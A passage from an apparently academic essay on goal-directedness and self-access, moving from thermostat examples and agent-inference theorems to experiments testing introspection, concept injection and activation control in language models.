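2. Group the rest into clusters according to how much information they share.
3. Test whether each cluster has an approximate blanket.
4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
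5. Sort the variables of each successful cluster into sensory, active and internal ones.

The developer implemented these steps and tried them on a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. The program had trouble with controllers that interacted, and quickly merged those that shared resources into one agent. It also merged controllers that did exactly the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. It was likely to miscategorize variables that rarely changed, so the developer altered the simulated controllers to avoid rare changes. The program has not yet found agents in real-world data.

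Two further proposals concern what happens inside the boundary, but the implementation did not include them. The first is a measure of memory. For an internal variable m and a delay of k steps, it is

Δ_m(k) = I(m_{t−k}; N_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, N_t without m).

A high value means that the past state of m helps predict the agent's next internal state, even given the agent's current inputs and outputs and the rest of its internal state. A cell in T3's log could score highly, because what the heater did earlier affects T3's next forecast. But so could the temperature of T3's casing, because it changes slowly. Even a genuine memory could hold past readings but not past commands, so one would also have to check what it recorded.

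The second proposal is to infer the agent's goals by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that best explains a system's behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit, so the method favours some over others, for instance simpler ones. It relies on behaviour much as methods that only observe a system from outside do, although it can also take internal states into account. It would probably assign the same goal to T1 and T2, because they switch the heater at the same temperatures.

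T2's stored target is especially hard for this method to find. If the register always contains 20, the first step will discard it as inactive. If the owner changes the target twice a year, the register may change too rarely for the program to classify it correctly. The method can overlook the part that determines the system's goal because the goal is stable. An experimenter who can write 18 into the register doesn't have to wait for it to change.

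### What each method needs

| Method | What the investigator must supply | What it can reveal about access |
|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery of agents | Ordinary and mechanism variables, and a way to set each of them | Whether information about consequences reached the system or the process that made it |
| Actual-causation analysis | A boundary, the rules by which the network changes state, and its state at each step | Whether stored information helped to cause a particular action |
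| Unsupervised agent discovery | A time series that includes the system's internal variables | Which parts might serve as memory, if someone implements the proposed measure |

Interventions give stronger evidence of access than recordings do, because a common cause can make one variable predict another even if the second never affects the first. Unsupervised agent discovery can therefore wrongly infer an effect whenever the recording leaves out something that influences several variables. Actual-causation analysis avoids this error without physical experiments, because the network's rules determine what would follow from every possible state. But it requires a complete description of the network, which investigators rarely have for anything larger than an animat.

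None of these methods tests for access to outputs by default, though the first algorithm of Kenton and colleagues can if its model includes the right variables. For T3, the model would need the temperature reading, the log and the next command as separate ordinary variables. An experimenter would hold the reading at 19.5 degrees and change the log from "on for the last twenty minutes" to "off for the last hour". T3's next command would change from "off" to "on", so the algorithm would draw an arrow from the log to the command. An arrow from the previous command to the log would show that the log records what T3 did. If nobody knew where T3 kept its log, the experimenter could use a high memory score to choose which cells to edit first.

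## What behaviour alone can show about access

An experimenter can test whether T3 has access to its outputs by editing its log and watching the next command, but this is often impossible. Suppose T4, the thermostat that can inspect and change its target, comes in a sealed case. An observer has only a record of its input readings and output commands, and wants to know whether anything inside has access to a target or to earlier commands.

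### The lookup table

She cannot prove that it does, however long her record is. Over any finite period, a lookup table could reproduce everything T4 does. Each entry pairs a possible sequence of readings with the command T4 would send next. A device with this table stores its readings, finds the matching entry and sends the command. When the fuel runs low, it acts as if it had lowered its target to 17, because the entries for those readings contain the commands T4 would send. No part of the table stores a target of 17 or 20. To make the device aim at 18, someone would have to rewrite every entry in which an 18-degree thermostat would act differently.

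The argument is more complicated for access to outputs. If T4 is deterministic, its record of past readings determines which commands it has sent, so a more capable device could compute them. The observer still can't tell whether the system in the case uses a log of its commands or only a log of its readings.

The table is expensive, though. If one bit arrives at each step, there are two possible sequences after one step, four after two, and so on. For 40 steps the number of entries is

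2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴¹ − 2 ≈ 2.2 trillion.

At one bit per command, this comes to about 275 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But if T4 takes one reading a minute, the table covers only forty minutes. A table for five hours would need about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So if something the size of a thermostat responds sensibly all day to whatever readings arrive, it isn't using a complete table. The observer has to choose the readings herself, because a device whose maker knew them in advance could cover the five hours by playing back 300 stored commands.

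Even if the complete table is ruled out, other devices without a separate goal variable remain possible. If T4's entire memory fits into 20 bits, it has about a million possible internal states. A table that gives the next state and the command for each combination of state and input bit needs only about 2.1 million entries, and it works indefinitely. If the maker numbers the states at random, the whole state number still determines the target, but no single digit or smaller group of digits holds it. Limits on size can therefore show that a system keeps the information its behaviour depends on in some compact form, but not that the rest of the system can pick out the target and use it.

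### Agent or device?

An observer who can't have proof might settle for a probability. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs and past outputs into the next output. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses outputs that serve it. Averaging over many device descriptions yields a probability M_d for the observed outputs, and averaging over many agent descriptions yields M_g. If both kinds of description start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

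P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the triangle's last move and to whatever was in the cell ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its moves a probability of e^(−11.31), or about 1 in 82,000, and the device descriptions gave them e^(−18.16), or about 1 in 77 million. Both probabilities are small because the triangle could have made many other sequences of moves, but their ratio, e^(6.85) ≈ 940, makes the probability that the triangle is an agent about 99.9 per cent. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and did the same for one that moved at random, with a probability of 92 per cent.

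Another triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. When the agent descriptions allowed only one goal throughout, the device descriptions predicted the moves better. When the agent descriptions allowed changes of goal, with a small penalty in probability, they predicted the moves much better than the device descriptions. An observer of T4 would face the same problem in a fuel shortage if she assumed that its target never changed.

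The result shows which kind of description predicts the behaviour more simply, but that description may not match what is inside the system. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between the two kinds, since "heat when it is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Their example at the other extreme is a neural network from the go-playing program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short, so the network counts as an agent whether or not anything in it represents winning.

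Access to outputs fits the classification even less well. In the grid, the device descriptions use the triangle's last move, while the agent descriptions need only its position and a goal. A triangle that depends on a record of its last move is therefore more likely to be classified as a device.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a score instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better one can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

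1. Choose the decision D and a utility function U that scores the outcomes.
2. For each average score that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This covers every level of competence without assuming anything else about the system.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and compare it with guessing at random.

For a single decision in situation s, the policies in the second step have the form π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s]), where β sets how reliably the system chooses well. If there are k options, the score is

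MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/k)].

Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese lies to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always goes away from it, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position.

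The score measures evidence, so it falls when a goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid with a cliff along one edge by enlarging the target area from one square to four. The best policies then scored lower for that goal, since more policies would have done well at it anyway.

T1, the metal strip, and T2, which stores its target, get the same score if they respond to the same temperatures in the same way, because nothing in the formula refers to a register. The score also depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score when it is measured against its own outputs, because some utility function rewards exactly those outputs. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues accept both points and suggest that including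 a neural network's hidden states among the variables might help, but a test that did so would no longer rely on behaviour alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants it now or would accept it later. However precisely an observer describes a goal, she can add another condition that the behaviour so far also fits. They also object that the score treats the mouse as a lone agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

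The point about extra conditions is a good objection to the hope that behaviour will single out one goal, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary. Once the decision and the utility function are fixed, a mouse that approaches the cheese four times in five always scores 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that such scores can be useful measures of how well a model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical that looking inside a system can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because the same goal can take so many forms in the weights, though they concede that the choice of classifier may be to blame. Testing each network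 on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned, so the failure is better evidence that weights are hard to read than that the networks don't differ. The networks also didn't need a variable to represent their goal, since each had learned only one task.

A better reason for caution comes from a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the mice's brains tracked their progress through a task, and the mice did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. Such an animal would have usable access to its progress, but an observer who saw only its competent behaviour might credit it with access to an explicit goal as well.

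### A goal for every behaviour

Some formal work studies when an observer can consistently treat a system as an agent, and sets aside whether it really is one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, which is all the evidence behaviour could provide. She looks for an imaginary environment, together with a success signal that the system cannot see, in which that behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The environment stands for what the system "believes", and the signal for what it "wants".

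Every deterministic system is the unique best performer in some such environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. T1 would then be a perfectly rational agent that believes it must switch at 20 degrees or fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour.

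Orseau's method can partly guard against goals contrived to fit every move by giving complicated descriptions less weight, since describing such a goal takes about as long as listing the moves. McGregor and colleagues agree that some attributions are more useful than others, but their framework cannot yet rank them. They also don't claim that a system reasons about the beliefs they attribute to it.

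One of their results shows that an attributed belief can differ greatly from what the information available to the system supports. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first move succeeds nine times in ten and takes it to room X. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to room Y. The system gets no success signal and can't tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, but in Y only action B brings success. The best choice is B, because A could help only if the system had already succeeded. An observer can therefore describe the system as believing that it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. The attributed belief assumes that the first move failed, which the system has no way to detect.

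### Goals, competence and prediction

Inferring a goal from behaviour also requires an assumption about how competent the system is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy π into a reward function R, which says what the system wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour:

π = p(R).

Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. T2 might want a 20-degree room and be good at getting it, or it might hate 20 degrees and be very bad at avoiding it. It might have no preferences and just follow its rule, or it might want only to send the commands it sends. More observation won't decide between these, because they all remain possible even if the observer knows what T2 would do in every situation.

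Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can turn any correct explanation into one where the system has no preferences, or one where it wants whatever it does, so these are always close to the simplest available. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols, so "hates 20 and always fails" is about as simple as "wants 20 and succeeds".

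These results require a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a peculiar language in which the true explanation was the shortest. The further claim that a sensible account of human preferences is more complex than the silly ones is only a conjecture, based on how detailed human irrationality is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's preferences must share assumptions about what counts as rational, which they did not get from observation alone.

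Opening the case would not completely settle this. If writing 18 into T2's register brings the room to 18 degrees, a sceptic can still say that T2 hates whatever number is in the register. Goal access, as defined earlier, depends on which outcome follows from the stored value and on what the system can do with that value, so establishing it doesn't require answering the sceptic.

Even if we assume a system is competent, its behaviour leaves a lot undetermined. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its internal causal model. In the setting where people have observed the system, this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision. An observer who sees those effects and knows the system's utility function wants to predict what it will do after something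 in the world changes.

The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Every patient is then also given a drug that holds their blood pressure at the good level. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond to treatment under these conditions, so the system's model could predict anything for them. Its predicted success rate across all patients could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent for treatment 1, and from 20 to 80 per cent for treatment 0. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

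If nine tenths of the patients had started with good blood pressure and the success rates had been the same, the ranges would be 90 to 100 per cent and 45 to 55 per cent, and she could be sure of treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues' theorem gives the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision in this way, for changes that fix variables at set values. They also report that behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system regards its decisions as fair or harmful. All of these results assume that the observer already knows the system's goal.

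### From good performance to an inner model

Some theorems let us infer what a system must contain from what it achieves. One of the best known is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear control systems in the mid-1970s. It applies to a controller that gets feedback about its error and drives that error to zero in the long run, despite disturbances of a known type and slight changes in the properties of the controlled system. Such a controller must contain a mechanism that can generate disturbances of the same type.

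Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, and each kilowatt of heating keeps a room 5 degrees warmer than outdoors. A controller that supplies one kilowatt for each degree below 20 settles at 17.5 degrees, because it needs an error of 2.5 degrees to keep 2.5 kilowatts flowing. Another controller adjusts its previous command:

u_{t+1} = u_t + k × (20 − T_t),

where u is the heating power, T is the temperature and k is a small positive number. It stops adjusting only at 20 degrees, by which time u has reached 3 kilowatts. The stored u is its model of a constant heat loss. If the loss rose and fell over the day, the controller would need an internal oscillation with a 24-hour period.

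In this example u is also the last command, so the theorem comes close to establishing output access. This is partly a coincidence, because if the controller also reacted directly to the current error, its command would differ from the sum it stored. The principle doesn't establish where the target is either, since the 20 could be stored in a register or built into the sensor's calibration.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had already claimed more broadly that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But their proof establishes that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system. By that standard, T1's strip could count as a model of the room. Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues published a more general version in 2025. Whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs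 about its environment that it updates as inputs arrive. The interpretation may be trivial, and they stress that the observer supplies it.

Jonathan Richens, David Abel and colleagues proved a stronger result the same year, from stronger assumptions. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the environment's rules don't change. They also assumed that the agent accepts instructions with up to n steps, and that its chance of carrying out each one is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy contains enough information to estimate the probabilities with which its actions lead from one state to another. The estimates improve as the instructions get longer and the agent's performance gets closer to the best possible.

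The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the heater warms the room with probability 0.7, and the agent must commit to one of two goals: that ten attempts to warm the room succeed more than k times, or that they succeed at most k times. For k = 6, a perfect agent picks "more than", which has a probability of about 0.65. For k = 7, it picks "at most", which has a probability of about 0.62. The switch shows that the heater works about seven times in ten. A hundred attempts would give a finer estimate. The theorem does not guarantee such estimates for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

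The recovered model describes the consequences of each action the agent could take. This is part of what output access requires, and no other result here comes as close to showing it from performance alone. But the investigator, not the agent, extracts the model. A lookup table with an entry for every instruction and every history would pass the same test, although no part of it could use the probabilities for anything else. The theorem also assumes that instructions reach the agent and affect what it does, so it can't show whether an agent has access to a goal of its own.

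Behaviour can sometimes reveal a trace of past outputs more directly. Suppose an observer gives a thermostat identical readings every day. On some days it heats at six o'clock and on others it doesn't, apparently at random, and it heats at seven only if it didn't at six. The readings can't explain the difference at seven, so something that varies with the earlier command must have survived inside. In symbols, with A for commands and X for the complete record of inputs,

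I(A_six; A_seven | X) > 0.

Even this does not prove that the thermostat recorded its command. It may have drawn one random number at five o'clock and used it for both decisions. To tell the two possibilities apart, someone would have to intervene by overriding the command at six and seeing whether the one at seven changed.

### What a theorem about access would have to say

The agent structure problem is the question of when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. "Structure" here means roughly a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the values used to choose among those actions.

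- A varied class of environments. In mazes without loops, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will find the exit without any map or plan.
- A measure of performance across the whole class. Let δ be how far a policy falls short of the ideal.
- A limit n on the length of the program. This excludes large lookup tables, but it must leave room for at least one real agent.
- A score, struct(π), from 0 for a plain lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

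The theorem would then say that every policy π that is no longer than n, and comes within δ of the ideal after t steps, satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where ε shrinks towards zero as t grows and δ gets smaller. This is an outline and not yet a conjecture, because it leaves most of its terms undefined. It could also turn out to be false, if some short program performs superbly with no such structure.

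For access, the main difficulty is defining the score. The table with a million randomly numbered states behaves exactly like T4, so the score would have to distinguish them by whether other processes can use the target. The environments would have to make that use worthwhile. If the owner keeps changing the target, and a thermostat has to adjust its heating, its forecast and its fuel order each time, the shortest program is probably one that stores the target once and lets all three processes read it. If the readings leave it unclear what the heater has been doing, and the thermostat's commands are partly random, a thermostat that performs well has to keep some record of its commands. Such a theorem would still be most informative about small programs, because a length limit high enough to allow a neural network with billions of weights also allows a great many lookup tables.

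## Tests of self-access in language models

Researchers can examine the inside of a language model, whereas an observer of a sealed thermostat has only its readings and commands. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these, change them partway through and run the model again from exactly the same point. The model can also answer questions about itself, so researchers can compare its answers with what they did to its activations, or with a different model's guesses from the same text.

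A language model's descriptions of its own thinking are poor evidence of self-access on their own, because models are trained on human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no way of doing.

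### Rival standards

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem does not meet this definition, because it most likely came from imitating human self-reports. The definition does allow a model to infer its own states the same way it would infer someone else's, which is how some philosophers think people know their own minds.

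Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that an accurate self-report caused by the state it describes isn't enough for introspection. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused your report, but you haven't introspected. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the process must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than a third party without special knowledge of the situation could get using the same amount of computation or less. A model could still meet this standard if an outsider could match its reliability only through a much longer analysis of its activations.

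Usable access, as defined earlier, does not depend on what outsiders know. T3, the thermostat that logs its commands, has usable access to its last command even if a technician with a meter on the wire knows it too. A model can therefore fail Song and colleagues' test and still have access to the state being tested. But if it passes, we can rule out that it got the answer from text anyone could read.

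Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report about its own state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The influence must also stay inside the network, so a model doesn't qualify if it infers from its own strange answers that someone has tampered with it. Finally, the model must register the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a network to make it more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The network would fail this last condition if it began "I am thinking about" and finished with "love" only because that had become the most likely word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

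### Guessing the sampling temperature

At each step, a language model's network gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score. The sampling temperature T, a setting that the user or developer chooses, controls how strongly the scores affect which candidate comes next. If z_i is the score of candidate i, its probability is

P(i) ∝ exp(z_i / T).

Suppose the model has only two candidate words and one scores 2 points higher. It picks the higher-scoring word 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 79 per cent of the time at 1.5. The temperature takes effect after the network has computed the scores, so it can affect the network only through the words already picked. T2, which keeps no record of its commands, also gets information about its own heating indirectly, from its thermometer.

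Comșa and Shanahan tried to get Gemini Pro 1.0 to report its sampling temperature. When they asked directly, it usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes it answered about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote, "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature affected each answer through the sentence, so both reports meet their definition of introspection. They offered these as examples and didn't measure how often the model was right.

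Song and colleagues repeated the test with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine requests three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 runs per model. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

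In a second study, Song and colleagues tested for privileged access by asking models to judge the temperature at which sentences had been written. Each model saw the request and the finished sentence, which either it or another model had written at a temperature of 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. They compared these judgements with those the writing models had made immediately after writing. The writing models were no more accurate than the other models, and neither group did better than guessing.

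A model could in principle have an advantage here because it computed the scores and could detect that its sentence contained words it had scored low, whereas another model would have to rely on its own scores. These models apparently didn't use their scores this way. The first study also poses a problem for the lenient definition, because an answer that follows the word "crazy" in the request is accurate only by luck. Comșa and Shanahan can reply that they were clarifying a concept, and that some reports may still have the right causal history even if most don't.

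### Predicting one's own answers

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested access to outputs a model had not yet produced. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might be asked whether its answer to a puzzle would be an even number. They also fine-tuned other models to predict the first models' behaviour. The prediction and the behaviour come from separate runs, so the model cannot read its prediction and do the opposite.

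The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, though Comșa and Shanahan describe the advantage as small and limited to short tasks. It is still evidence of privileged access, because the other models had been trained on the same kind of information about that behaviour.

Song and other colleagues offered a different explanation in a separate 2025 paper. According to Lindsey, they argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. After controlling for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but sees no sign that they are aware of their own processing.

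The similarity explanation weakens the case for a special faculty of introspection more than the case for access. A model might predict its answer by running part of the computation that would produce it, and a close copy could predict that answer in the same way. This method would still give the model access to its outputs, just as a device without a log can recompute its past commands from its past inputs.

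### Concepts placed in the network

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, changed activations directly. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when the prompt asked about dust, then subtracted the average for other words:

v_dust = a_dust − a_average.

Lindsey then added a multiple of this pattern to the activations h of one layer, while the model was reading a question and answering it:

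h′ = h + α × v_dust.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they might insert a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept correctly, and reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word for that concept. The report has to come first because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason can detect the tampering by reading its own text.

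Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in tests with 50 inserted concepts, at the insertion strength and layer that worked best. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. A strength and layer chosen in advance might have done worse. The model never reported a thought in 100 trials with nothing inserted, but an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent would be consistent with that result.

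Weaker insertions usually went unnoticed, and stronger ones dominated the answer. In one failed trial with the pattern for "ocean" inserted, the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean was calm. The concept affected the model's output but was not available for an accurate report, much as a blindsight patient's guesses depend on a line he says he can't see.

Several controls make simple explanations of the successes less likely.

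- The patterns might have made the model say yes to anything. But when Lindsey inserted them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, it didn't say yes more often.
- Any disturbance might have been enough. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then they produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials.
- The model might have claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to mention the word. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked, and the detection rate was still 18 per cent in 50 trials.

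The model also had to be told what to look for. When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

In a related test, Lindsey inserted a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. When asked, every model did well above chance at both naming the concept and copying the sentence, so the insertions didn't simply act like extra words in the text.

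### Words placed in a model's mouth

The labels that chat systems use to mark a model's own words can be false, because a developer can write part of the model's reply.

To test whether models notice when a reply is not their own, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Someone reading only the text could have reached the same conclusion, because "bread" was an unlikely answer. So Lindsey repeated the test, but inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations for the sentence, before the reply. The visible text was the same, but the model called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for saying it.

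Lindsey repeated this experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect depended on inserting the pattern for the word in the reply, and on inserting it before the later question. Inserting it during that question had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but it also appeared in other models.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for something like an efference copy. The model seems to compare the word in its reply with a state from before the reply, but that state may not be a record of what it was going to say. The insertion might instead make "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence. In either case, the model's judgement of its output depends on information that is not in the text, and a researcher can mislead the model by changing that information, as someone could mislead T3 by editing its log.

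The layer best for detecting inserted thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey ran all these experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how well later models would do.

### Privileged access may not be enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They add the second requirement because everything a network does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as favourable uses its internal states, but nobody would call this introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' overall size passed some threshold would not qualify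 either.

Singh and colleagues first looked at experiments in which models had to predict labels based on their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had used a classifier to sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences fairly well. But the classifier had learned from sentences labelled by whether they described something unethical, so the model might have been judging the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

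A second experiment tested cases where a model's prompt contradicted what it had learned, for example by stating that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to sort the strength of each belief into one of three classes. Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time about the true belief and 42 per cent about the false one. A simple classifier given only the input codes for pairs of names such as "France" and "Rome" was right 57 and 50 per cent of the time. A model could therefore succeed without using the states that the labels described, so the experiment can't show whether Gemma used them.

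Lindsey's insertions avoid this problem because the input is the same whether or not anyone has changed the activations. Singh and colleagues object that the model may detect only that something is unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. They used models with public weights because outsiders can't change the activations of Claude models.

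Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B performed roughly as Claude had when choosing between "inserted thought" and "nothing", detecting a fair share of insertions with very few false alarms. But they also reported inserted thoughts in the gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third option for reporting a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "inserted thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

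The best reply to the view that Claude only detected an anomaly is that detection doesn't explain how it could name the concept, as Lindsey's test required. A sceptic can answer that once the model has detected an anomaly, the inserted pattern makes it more likely to produce the right word. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that detection is independent of content, so models detect an anomaly without identifying the concept.

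Singh and colleagues point out that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, so they don't conclude that models can't introspect. They also note that success in the three-option test wouldn't prove second-order computation, and they want evidence from the network's internal organisation as well.

The question of introspection matters much less for usable access. A system has access to one fact about itself if it can tell that its state is unusual and use this to answer a question. Lindsey's results support this modest kind of access in a minority of trials, even if Singh and colleagues are right about introspection.

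### Controlling a state that the text does not reveal

Lindsey also tested write access, meaning whether models can control their internal states as well as read them. Models were asked to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations matched the pattern for the word more closely when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to. But the prompt named the word, so an outsider who read the prompt would also have known what the model was supposed to represent.

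Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They define a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the model's input and output text can't reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. They based their experiment on studies in which people try to enlarge an on-screen circle whose size depends on their brain activity, without being told how the size is calculated.

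1. The prompt tells the model to maximise a score, but to output only one fixed sentence.
2. The experimenters record its activations as it produces the sentence.
3. A classifier, trained for instance to tell positive from negative sentences, gives a probability p that the activations belong to a positive one.
4. The model receives 100p, rounded down, as its score.
5. This repeats for 50 turns.

Aoki and colleagues reversed the scoring in a second condition and used random scores in a third. A model that could control the hidden quantity should end with a higher p under normal than under reversed scoring. They also asked the model whether the sentence was positive or negative, to see whether its judgement changed.

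The study covered four Llama and Qwen models, five layers of each, and three subjects (sentiment, ethics and factual truth). Two measures for each combination made 120 tests. In 45 of them, the difference was statistically significant in the expected direction after a correction for the number of tests. All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation for p. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 significant results and factual truth for only 8. In the sentiment results, p tended to rise over the turns even when the scores were random.

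Since 45 significant results are hard to attribute to chance, the scores probably did affect the activations. But they could have done so without the model controlling its activations. A high score is a kind of praise, and reading praise could make the activations more positive. Normal scoring would then push p up, while reversed scoring would give a high p a low score and push it down. This would also help explain why sentiment produced the most positive results.

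The weak results don't show that the models lack access to these states either, and Aoki and colleagues say that failure on their task doesn't rule out the ability. The task also requires learning by trial and error, but their models always chose the highest-scoring next word, which left little room for trying things out. The aquarium experiment shows that activations can vary even when the sentence is fixed.

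### Goals that someone can decode, use or report

An experimenter may be able to decode a goal from a system's internal states even if the system doesn't use that information. A system can also use a goal without being able to report it, as T2 does, or report a goal that doesn't guide its behaviour. The thermostat with the faulty wire would do the latter if it displayed the 20 in its register while steering towards 17.

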